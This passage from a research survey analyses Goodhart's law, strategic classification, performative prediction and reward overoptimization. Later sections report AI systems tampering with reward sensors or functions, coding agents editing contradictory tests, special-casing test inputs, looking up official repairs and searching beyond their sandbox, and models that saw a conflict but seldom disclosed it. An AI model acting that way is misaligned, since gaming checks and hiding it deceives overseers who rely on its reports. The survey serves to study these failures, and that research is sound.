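Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions in a fixed environment. The environment can include people who react to what the robot does, such as an owner who locks the dust bag after seeing the robot tip it out, but not people who react to the choice of reward function, such as applicants who read the hiring rule. With such people in the environment, changing the reward would also change the probabilities of what happens next, and the definition requires those to be the same for both rewards.

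Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell fix the set of possible states in advance, and only the robot changes the state. The results on weak and strong Goodhart assume a fixed joint distribution of goal and error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspected that feedback from users produces heavy tails, but their theorems take the tail as given.

A joint distribution also can't show whether raising the proxy will raise the goal. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses the example of open-source contributions. Skilled engineers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. Suppose skill and contributions both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. An employer who selects people with a contribution score of 2 gets an average skill of 1.6 in either case. But if the employer pays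 randomly chosen people to raise their scores to 2, their average skill rises to 1.6 only if contributing builds skill, and otherwise stays at 0. The tail theorems give the same answer for both cases because the joint distribution is the same.

### Publishing a rule to people who can respond

Researchers had a mathematical model of how people respond to a metric before Garrabrant posted his taxonomy. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with Goodhart's law and the example of a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can get their children in by buying books that nobody reads.

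Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and may change his characteristics at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes a change if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original characteristics.

Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 50 books, and each extra book costs 0.1. A family will then buy up to 19 books to get in. If the school requires 50 books, it admits children from homes that started with as few as 31. If it requires 69, it admits exactly the children it wants, but families that started with 50 to 68 books must buy some they don't need.

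This works because the cost is *separable*, meaning that it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

where x is the original state and y the new one. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns from labeled examples and comes as close as one likes to the best possible accuracy. It works even when the true rule is too complicated for a computer to learn efficiently, because people's responses blur the fine detail. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a rule that no small change would improve is hard to find, under a similar assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

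Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate of the spammers' costs was rather inaccurate. The method depends on what it costs people to fake the proxy, which a model with only one agent does not include.

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart build a structural model of a similar problem, in which people's behavior follows from their costs and benefits. A statistician fits a prediction rule to honest data and then applies it to people who can alter their characteristics at a known cost. Hennessy and Goodhart's remedy is to judge each candidate rule on the data that people would produce in response to it.

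Suppose the prediction is 2x, people want a high prediction, and raising x by m costs them 2m². Each person's net gain is 2m − 2m², which is largest at m = 0.5, so everyone chooses that value. Every prediction is then too high by 1, and the statistician can correct this by subtracting 1. The idea that people respond to a target long predates the taxonomy and comes from Goodhart's own experience with monetary policy.

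### Gaming and improvement

In Hardt and colleagues' game, changing the proxy never changes the goal. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies this as a key assumption of the standard model. The assumption is reasonable if families buy books and leave them unread, but some families might read them, which could change the goal.

Miller and colleagues define the improvement from a rule as the average value of the goal after people respond to the rule minus the average value before. They say the rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise. The gaming label is slightly too broad, since it includes rules that nobody responds to.

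They then prove that designing good incentives involves working out what causes what. Imagine a procedure that takes data on any set of characteristics, along with the costs of changing them, and always gives a correct answer. It either finds a rule that encourages improvement or reports that there isn't one. Someone who knew which characteristics were directly connected could use this procedure to find the direction of every connection:

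1. Choose two connected characteristics and treat one of them as the goal.
2. Set the costs so that people can afford to change only the other one.
3. If the procedure finds a rule, the characteristic that people can change is a cause of the goal. If it finds none, the influence runs the other way.

The proof assumes that people can always raise an effect by changing one of its causes. Since observational data generally can't show which of two variables causes the other, no procedure that uses only such data can always get incentives right.

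Miller and colleagues go further and write that any successful attempt to encourage improvement must have solved a causal problem. That is too strong for a single success, because an employer may find one good bonus scheme by luck without knowing why it works. Miller and colleagues do acknowledge that the theorem doesn't make good incentives impossible, since experiments can supply the missing causal knowledge.

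One of their examples also qualifies Garrabrant's advice to intervene only if the proxy causes the goal. Suppose studying raises skill, skill raises test scores, and an employer rewards only the scores. Scores don't cause skill, so the advice would be to leave them alone. But let s be the change in someone's studying and t the change in their score, with a cost of

½(ps² + 2qst + rt²), where pr − q² = 1.

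If each point of score is worth 1, people change their studying by −q. A negative q means that raising studying and the score together takes less effort than raising each separately. With q = −0.5, studying and average skill both rise by 0.5. The employer can therefore raise skill by rewarding a symptom of it, as long as people find it easier to raise the symptom partly by studying.

*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that labeling a visible characteristic causal or non-causal is sometimes meaningless, because people often change it by hidden means. A test score may rise because someone studied or because someone cheated, and only studying raises skill. The objection also applies to Garrabrant's advice.

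Miller and colleagues don't cite the taxonomy. They build on strategic classification and on Pearl's work on causation, and they mention research by Tom Everitt and others on the incentives of decision-makers.

### When predictions change the outcome

A proxy can change the goal even if nobody tries to game it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. The bank can retrain its model on the latest data, but each new model changes the data again.

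The following figures adapt a small biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues to a bank that predicts defaults. If the bank predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of high-risk borrowers and 30% of low-risk borrowers default. Raising or lowering the prediction by one percentage point moves the actual default rate by a fifth of a point in the same direction.

| Model | Predicted default rate, high-risk borrowers | Actual rate | Average squared error |
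|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| After repeated retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest possible error | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The bank first predicts 70% and observes 74%. It then predicts 74% and observes 74.8%, and both figures soon converge to 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call the model that predicts 75% *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

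They prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how much the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks to zero when this ratio is below 1. In the example, each gap is a fifth of the one before. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the same condition and notes that convergence is not guaranteed without it.

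Retraining can fail if a small change in the prediction makes people's responses jump. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

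Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the one with the lowest error if the loss is sufficiently curved and doesn't change too fast with the data. But a close model can still have high error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest error of all, and retraining reliably converges to it when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

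Reducing the error also doesn't necessarily serve the goal. In the table, the model with the lowest error raises the default rate of high-risk borrowers from 75% to 77%, because more extreme outcomes are easier to predict. A bank that wanted its loans repaid might prefer a less accurate model. The theorem covers when a proxy stops moving, but not whether the goal is better met by then.

Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of their framework, and they give the first conditions under which retraining overcomes gaming. Their discussion of related work covers strategic classification, causal inference and learning from changing data, but not the Goodhart taxonomy.

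### Machines that tamper with their rewards

The programs themselves can also interfere with the proxy. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They model this by adding a corruption function to a Markov decision process. In each state, the function turns the true reward into the reward the robot observes.

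If any true reward and any corruption are possible, the robot can't learn what to do. Every possible world has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the change. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it can't tell, for example, whether the reward for standing in the shower is false, or the reward for baking cakes is false and the owner wants it in the shower. It therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. As a result, its worst-case loss relative to the best policy is at least half that of the worst possible robot.

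Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of worlds in which at most two states are corrupt and every state is easy to reach. Even there, a robot designed to correct for corruption can lose most of the available reward. With 10 states that might be corrupt, its loss approaches 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1.

Their remedy is to let the robot learn about a state while it is somewhere else, for example from stories or a supervisor's evaluations. If at most q states are corrupt and the robot can learn about the shower from more than 2q different states, most of the reports will be right. If only one state is corrupt, the robot needs reports from three states.

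Everitt and colleagues write that the source of the corruption is "unimportant" in their basic model, but it matters once they choose a remedy. A short circuit affects only what the robot perceives in the shower, so reports from other rooms help. If a supervisor has the same mistaken belief everywhere, the majority of reports will be wrong. They suggest analyzing irrational supervisors under different assumptions.

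*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) represents causes explicitly with *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the program's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what can affect what. A program can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The lack of such a path therefore rules out a motive for tampering, while a path shows only that a motive is possible.

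In their main example, a program should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first, but the user corrects the function if the program passes the user. The program can also edit the function by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learner edits it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

One remedy is to have the program judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by editing a future one. If the program takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason to avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. A program that ignores this effect has no such reason, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

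Even if the program can't edit its reward function, it may be able to stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because the function is unchanged and only its input is false. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing rewards on the program's beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of on the latest image. A program that can predict what it would see after removing the pictures has a record of where the real diamonds are. Editing the reward function and faking its input both produce a high observed reward without completing the task, but the remedy for one doesn't fix the other.

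The corrupted-reward model first appeared in May 2017, about seven months before Garrabrant's post, so it can't have come from the taxonomy. The 2019 paper cites Demski and Garrabrant's survey but not the taxonomy. Two of its co-authors, Krakovna and Kumar, classified reward tampering as a causal Goodhart failure in separate work that year.

### Manheim's multi-agent extension

The taxonomy led directly to one further account of failures with several agents, Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In *accidental steering*, several systems together create conditions that at least one of them didn't predict. In *coordination failures*, systems fail to cooperate when they could all do better by cooperating. The other kinds involve hostile or exploitative behavior, in which one system may exploit information about another's proxy,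 feed the other system false or selective data, or take over its goal.

Accidental steering covers cases that Manheim and Garrabrant had called adversarial, even though two trading programs can ruin each other's predictions without either planning to exploit the other. Manheim provides definitions and examples but no theorems. A reader who wants to know how much false data a system can tolerate would need work like Everitt and colleagues' majority rule.

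### Does a definition need a cause?

Skalse and colleagues regard reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They argue that a reward function could in principle forbid every kind of tampering if the state included the effects of tampering. They therefore find the distinction between tampering and other ways of exploiting a reward somewhat imprecise, and they note that the corrupted-reward model covers both.

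There is a good case for ignoring mechanisms in this way, because a definition based on returns covers causes that nobody has thought of, while a list of causes may be incomplete. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem applies whether the bad policy exploits a broken sensor, a forgotten room or a gullible supervisor. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem likewise applies whether borrowers lied on their forms or high interest rates ruined them, as long as the data don't shift too much.

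Everitt and colleagues reply, in effect, that an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't capture some distinctions. The user's correction and the program's own edit can change the same number in the reward function, and only someone who has decided which changes are legitimate can call one of them tampering. Skalse and colleagues could answer that the true reward already reflects that decision, since the owner ends up with diamonds in one case and rocks in the other. That answer shows that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't help the designer choose between changing how the program judges its plans and changing what its reward depends on.

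An outcome definition can also cover the job applicants if publishing a hiring rule counts as the company's action and the applicants' responses count as part of the environment. Each possible bar then has a return, and a company that knew every return could choose the best bar without knowing why the others were worse. But the company has observed results only for the bars it has tried. If it has only used a bar of 2, it needs to know that applicants are padding their scores, and by how much, to predict that a bar of 2.9 would bring the share of good hires back to 80%.

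## Overoptimization experiments and which framing they test

Unlike the hiring company, researchers who run a simulation can specify both the proxy and the true reward, optimize the proxy as far as they like, and record what happens to the true reward. Such an experiment tests a framing only if some possible result would count against that framing.

### Nine flawed proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxies for four environments: an Atari game and the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues later reused. The proxies have three kinds of flaw. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right things but gives one too much or too little weight. A proxy with an *ontological* flaw uses the wrong measure for a concept, such as judging congestion by average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a flaw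 of *scope* measures too small an area, such as a single stretch of road.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighted | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
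| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | Misweighted | No | – |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighted | No | – |
| Video game | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | – |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of the patient's costs | Ontological | Yes | No |

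Pan and colleagues made their agents more or less capable by changing network size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the nine settings, true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

The speed proxy, which led cars to block the on-ramps, shows how this can happen. Suppose nine cars are on a highway and a tenth, controlled by the program, is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten slow down to 24 meters per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine travel at 30 and the average over all ten is 27. Stopping scores higher on the proxy, even though the tenth car never arrives. In the simulator, small neural networks merged and larger ones stopped, so a designer who had tested only small ones would have missed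 the problem.

Pan and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes but not the Goodhart taxonomy. The proxy that ignores political cost is the clearest case of omission, and the true reward did fall. But the theorem assumes complete optimization and a low enough floor, so a different result would not have refuted it. The theorem doesn't cover three of the four harmless proxies, because they misweighted attributes without omitting any.

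The experiment did not test hackability either. All nine proxies were probably hackable, and the definition makes no claim about how many of them an agent will exploit. The experiment did test a claim about capability, which would have been refuted if larger networks had come closer to what the designer wanted. In these settings, they often did not.

### A reward model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured overoptimization in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* reward model, in place of people. It labeled pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels.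 They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold score of any response.

The experiments used two optimization methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, the distance d from the starting model was measured as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n.

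The gain in gold score, R, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the gain per unit of distance before overoptimization reduces it, and β describes how fast that gain falls. In best-of-n, the average gain per unit of distance starts at α and falls by β with every further unit. In reinforcement learning, it falls by β each time the distance grows by a factor of about 2.7. Each method has its own values of α and β. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n.

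| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold gain if β were 0 | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2.5 here, or about 1,400 responses. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to zero at about 148. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so they advise against using it to compare methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score.

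Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Language model size made little difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks exploit traffic proxies more. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both models could already write competent responses before optimization began. Pan and colleagues' agents had to learn from scratch what they could do,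 so a larger network may have found exploits that a smaller one never would.

### Did the taxonomy predict the curves?

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trying different forms on their data, not by deriving them from the taxonomy. They settled on the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. This was an advance prediction, but it tested the formula and not any theory of why proxies fail. The four categories appear only in the discussion, where Gao and colleagues match them to parts of the curves.

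| Category | What it would mean here | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy relies on noisy features | The gap between the slope of the proxy score and α |
| Extremal | Optimized responses are unlike the proxy's training data | Mostly in β, and so in the fall |
| Causal | The proxy relies on features that go with quality but don't produce it | In the same place as regressional effects |
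| Adversarial | The language model manipulates the proxy | Nowhere, because the models were too weak |

For regressional Goodhart, the paper uses Manheim and Garrabrant's model, in which the gold score and the noise are normal and independent, and the average gold score rises in proportion to the proxy score. Such noise can make the gold score rise more slowly but cannot make it fall. The gold score did fall, so normal noise cannot be the only problem. This is the paper's most informative use of the taxonomy, because a curve that never fell would have been compatible with noise alone.

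The fall in gold score isn't necessarily extremal, because noise with a different distribution could also cause it, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Heavy-tailed noise would cause such a fall. Independent noise of any kind can't make best-of-n worse than a random choice, so a gold score below its starting value would rule out such noise. With the coefficients in the table, reaching that point would take about 200 billion sampled responses. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores in most of their measurements, which counts somewhat against the heavy-tailed explanation.

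The causal row differs from the original taxonomy. Gao and colleagues' example is a proxy that favors long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on the proxy produces longer answers that are no better. But Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal category for interventions, and best-of-n only selects among sampled answers. By their definitions, the long answers would be a regressional or extremal failure, and a best-of-n experiment could not produce a causal failure.

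The experiment can separate at most two of the four categories, because causal effects are indistinguishable from regressional ones and adversarial effects are absent. Even that separation depends on how α and β are interpreted. Gao and colleagues interpret the decrease in β with proxy size as a gain in robustness, but they did not check whether the responses the proxy overrated were the ones unlike the training data.

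They also derive the expected effect of repeatedly collecting new labels and retraining the proxy during optimization. In reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance over k rounds should add βd log k to the gold score. The regressional part should not improve, since α doesn't appear in that expression. This prediction follows from the assumption that α and β stay constant from round to round, not from the taxonomy. If fresh labels did improve α, that assumption would be wrong, but the taxonomy would be unaffected.

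Omission is another candidate explanation. Gao and colleagues compare extremal failures to the case of a proxy that ignores relevant features, and they note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments produced very similar curves. Testing the omission theorem itself would require finding features that the gold model rewards and the proxy ignores, then checking whether optimization reduces them.

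Gao and colleagues point out two limits of their setup. Reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people, so a proxy may track a gold model better than it would track people. The labels people give may also differ from what they want, and no experiment with an artificial gold standard can capture that difference.

The later experiments on Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule and Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty tested the formal framings more strictly, because either method could have failed to stop the losses it was designed to prevent.

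### Newer models and more data

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how their curves depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, started from a theory of that dependence. They imagine that the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, a fraction p of the responses are relevant. A developer has C comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the prompt, and a limit K on the KL divergence. The gain in true reward then satisfies

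gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pC)}).

The second term in the braces is there because C comparisons involve at most 2C responses. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so can at best pick the best relevant response among those 2C. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 1%, the gain is at most 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and at most 4.2 with 300,000, however large K is.

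They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, and fitted four curves to these scores. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the predicted growth in proportion to √(log C) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √C and 57.1% for C.

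This was a real test, since either of those faster forms could have fit best. It was much less decisive about log C, which explained 99.0%. √(log C) fit significantly better than log C for the larger proxies with noiseless labels, but log C fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

In this model, the competing curves correspond to different tails of the reward distribution. The highest reward among many draws grows like √(log C) for normal rewards, like log C for exponential rewards, and like a power of C for power-law rewards. The C and √C curves fit poorly, which is evidence against very heavy tails in the gold scores, although the tail theorems also depend on the tail of the error.

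The theory explains how high the peak can be, but not why the gold score falls after it. The proof by Aouad and colleagues uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. The average proxy reward of any policy then equals its average true reward, so raising one always raises the other. Overoptimization can occur in this model only if the proxy is worse than the data allow. They cite both the taxonomy and hackability as background, but neither was the source of the formula or any of its rivals.

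They also didn't train a language model by reinforcement learning. Besides using best-of-n, they gave more weight to sampled responses with high proxy scores, which approximates what training with a KL penalty would ideally produce. Their results therefore extend the earlier work's best-of-n findings to newer and larger models more firmly than its reinforcement-learning findings.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also covers generative reward models, which write out a verdict, often with reasons, instead of just a number. Such a model can reason better as a judge without becoming more robust when developers train another model against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines this by training language models on the judges' preferences and ranking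 the results in tournaments. Like the earlier scaling studies, it varies the reward model's capacity and training method, which are practical choices rather than categories of failure.

### Best-of-n as a test case

Best-of-n is convenient for theory because the experimenter sets the amount of optimization with a single number. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking in this setting as the existence of a threshold beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. By this definition, hacking in the best-of-n example above begins at about 1,400 responses, although the gold score at a million responses is still well above its starting value. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count this as hacking if the original language model is the reference policy.

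*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to curb the fall without retraining the reward model. It adapts curiosity-driven exploration, which rewards a program for seeking out the unfamiliar, to make selection more pessimistic. An earlier pessimistic method has been proved optimal if the reward model is accurate on average over responses from the original language model. A reward model that meets this condition can still be inaccurate on rare responses, which best-of-n finds when n is large.

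The extremal category suggests a remedy of scoring unfamiliar responses pessimistically. Success would support the extremal reading of β if the method worked by lowering the scores of those responses and an equally large penalty on ordinary ones did not help. A better final score alone would not show this, since any method that weakens optimization can keep that score from falling.

### The missing experiment

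No published experiment seems to have set out to separate the four Goodhart categories. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) come closest in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, where they sort examples of coding-agent failures into these categories. But they train their detector on other labels: whether the agent received a reward, whether it got the reward through an exploit and whether someone had told it to hack. The detector's success therefore can't show whether the categories differ in practice.

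Researchers could run part of the missing experiment with existing tools. Using a gold reward model, they could add independent noise of known size to one proxy and remove one kind of response from another proxy's training data. If Gao and colleagues' interpretation is right, the noise should mainly widen the gap between the proxy's slope and α, and the missing data should mainly raise β. The opposite pattern would count against their interpretation. Aouad and colleagues did something similar to the noise test, using noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. However, they looked only at peak scores and did not estimate α and β.

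The other two categories need a different setting. A causal failure requires a system whose actions change the relationship between proxy and goal, and an adversarial failure requires an agent that can influence its own evaluation. Gao and colleagues thought their models could not influence how they were evaluated and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. Coding agents now can, but the scaling studies above examine choices among written responses.

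### Coding agents and contradictory tests

Developers often reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests. The tests are a proxy for correct code. An agent may be able to edit them, write a program that recognizes the test inputs, or find a known solution.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents 20 small programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because one of each task's five tests contradicted its written specification. In one task, the program had to recognize palindromes regardless of punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that their work had to pass all the tests to be accepted. They counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the tests or its program passed the contradictory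 test.

Two Claude models never cheated in 120 episodes each. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of theirs. They recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

This experiment tested a framing from criminology. Ozer and Nti preregistered that pressure would increase cheating and that a warning about a human auditor would reduce it. Neither effect remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a later, exploratory run, they added a sentence stating that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it. No cheating occurred in any of the 280 episodes, including those from two models added to the study later. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from uncertainty about which instruction to obey.

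Because the specification is explicit, one can compare this behavior with the formal definitions. Let the proxy be the number of tests passed and the true reward be how many of the five test inputs the program handles as the specification requires.

| Behavior | Proxy: tests passed | True reward: inputs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the specification | 4 | 5 |
| Follow it, but special-case the contradictory test | 5 | 4 |
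| Follow it and edit the contradictory test | 5 | 5 |

Special-casing raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the two rewards are a hackable pair. Editing the test leaves the program correct, so it doesn't lower the true reward unless that reward also includes leaving the test file alone, as the instructions required. Ozer and Nti's label covers both kinds of cheating, but under Skalse and colleagues' definition, whether editing the test counts as hacking depends on what the designer has included in the true reward.

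### Retrieving a known solution

Benchmark designers often build programming tasks from real software repairs. If they leave later versions of the software in the project's history, an agent can look up the repair. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 successful attempts by agents on five benchmarks. They call a success *unearned* if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to measure. They call it a *violation* only if there is also evidence that the agent knowingly bypassed the evaluation, manipulated it or misrepresented its work, in a way that affected its grade or was meant to.

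On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose among Anthropic's models from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. A model that stops looking up answers may fail those tasks, which lowers its rate by removing them from the count. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%, so this effect explains little of the fall at Anthropic. The models did not all have the same access to project histories and the internet, and Luo and colleagues present the trend as descriptive.

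These figures don't measure how true reward changes with optimization. If the goal is a working repair, as it may be for a company that just wants its software fixed, a copy of the official repair has as high a true reward as an honest solution. Luo and colleagues want to find out how well the model can program, and a copied repair has no value for that purpose.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counts models' attempts to look up the answer in a setting where no attempt can succeed. Agents worked on 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, with no internet access and no later versions in the project's history. Nearly every model still looked for the answer at some point, and some went on to search the rest of the computer. Gui doesn't count routine browsing of a project's history or recalling a solution seen in training as reward hacking.

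A failed search doesn't raise the proxy reward and generally doesn't raise the true reward either, so it doesn't meet any of the formal definitions in this environment. It may still reveal a habit that would earn reward in other environments. Gui argues that models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. Testing this would require training similar models with and without such leaks.

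*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews related evidence from Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models sometimes rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to, in less than 1% of cases in new environments. The review notes that the training was artificial and that the other study it considers under reward hacking, by Bondarenko and colleagues, measured a different phenomenon and defined it imprecisely. It rates the combined evidence from the two studies as a weak positive signal.

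### Intent and a second reward

The formal definitions do not require an agent to act knowingly. As *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* observes, earlier research treats the gap between proxy and goal as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. The highway program that stopped its car on the ramp did not need to know that it was cheating. Luo and colleagues include the requirement for a practical reason, which is to distinguish agents that exploit a benchmark from tests that accept bad work. Tests that accept bad work need to be improved even if every agent is honest.

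However, intent is hard to establish from a record of actions. In Luo et al., two authors independently labeled 39 attempts and agreed on 31. The automated judges matched them on all 31, but that comparison leaves out the eight cases that people found difficult. Belenky et al.'s detector ranked a random hack above a random honest attempt 95% of the time when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 62% of the time when the reasoning was removed. A detector trained without the reasoning reached 76%. An agent that explained itself less would be harder to catch, although its effect on the true reward would be the same.

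The taxonomy is more useful here than it was for the reward-model curves, because identifying the cause suggests a repair. Luo and colleagues traced many violations to solutions left in the project's history, so one repair is to remove access to them. They found that blocking one route could leave the same information available through another, so they tested each repair with new attempts. They also cite an audit in which OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4% of the time on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see the scoring function in the first set. That would fit Garrabrant's advice to keep a measure secret from the people it is used to judge, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

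To apply the outcome-based definitions, researchers need a second reward that agents can't easily raise by the same trick. SpecBench, which Luo and colleagues also describe, compares an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on hidden tests. The hidden tests serve as the gold reward model, so researchers could increase optimization on the visible tests and look for the point where the hidden score falls. This would detect programs that only recognize the visible test inputs, but not an agent that copied the official solution, because it would pass both sets.
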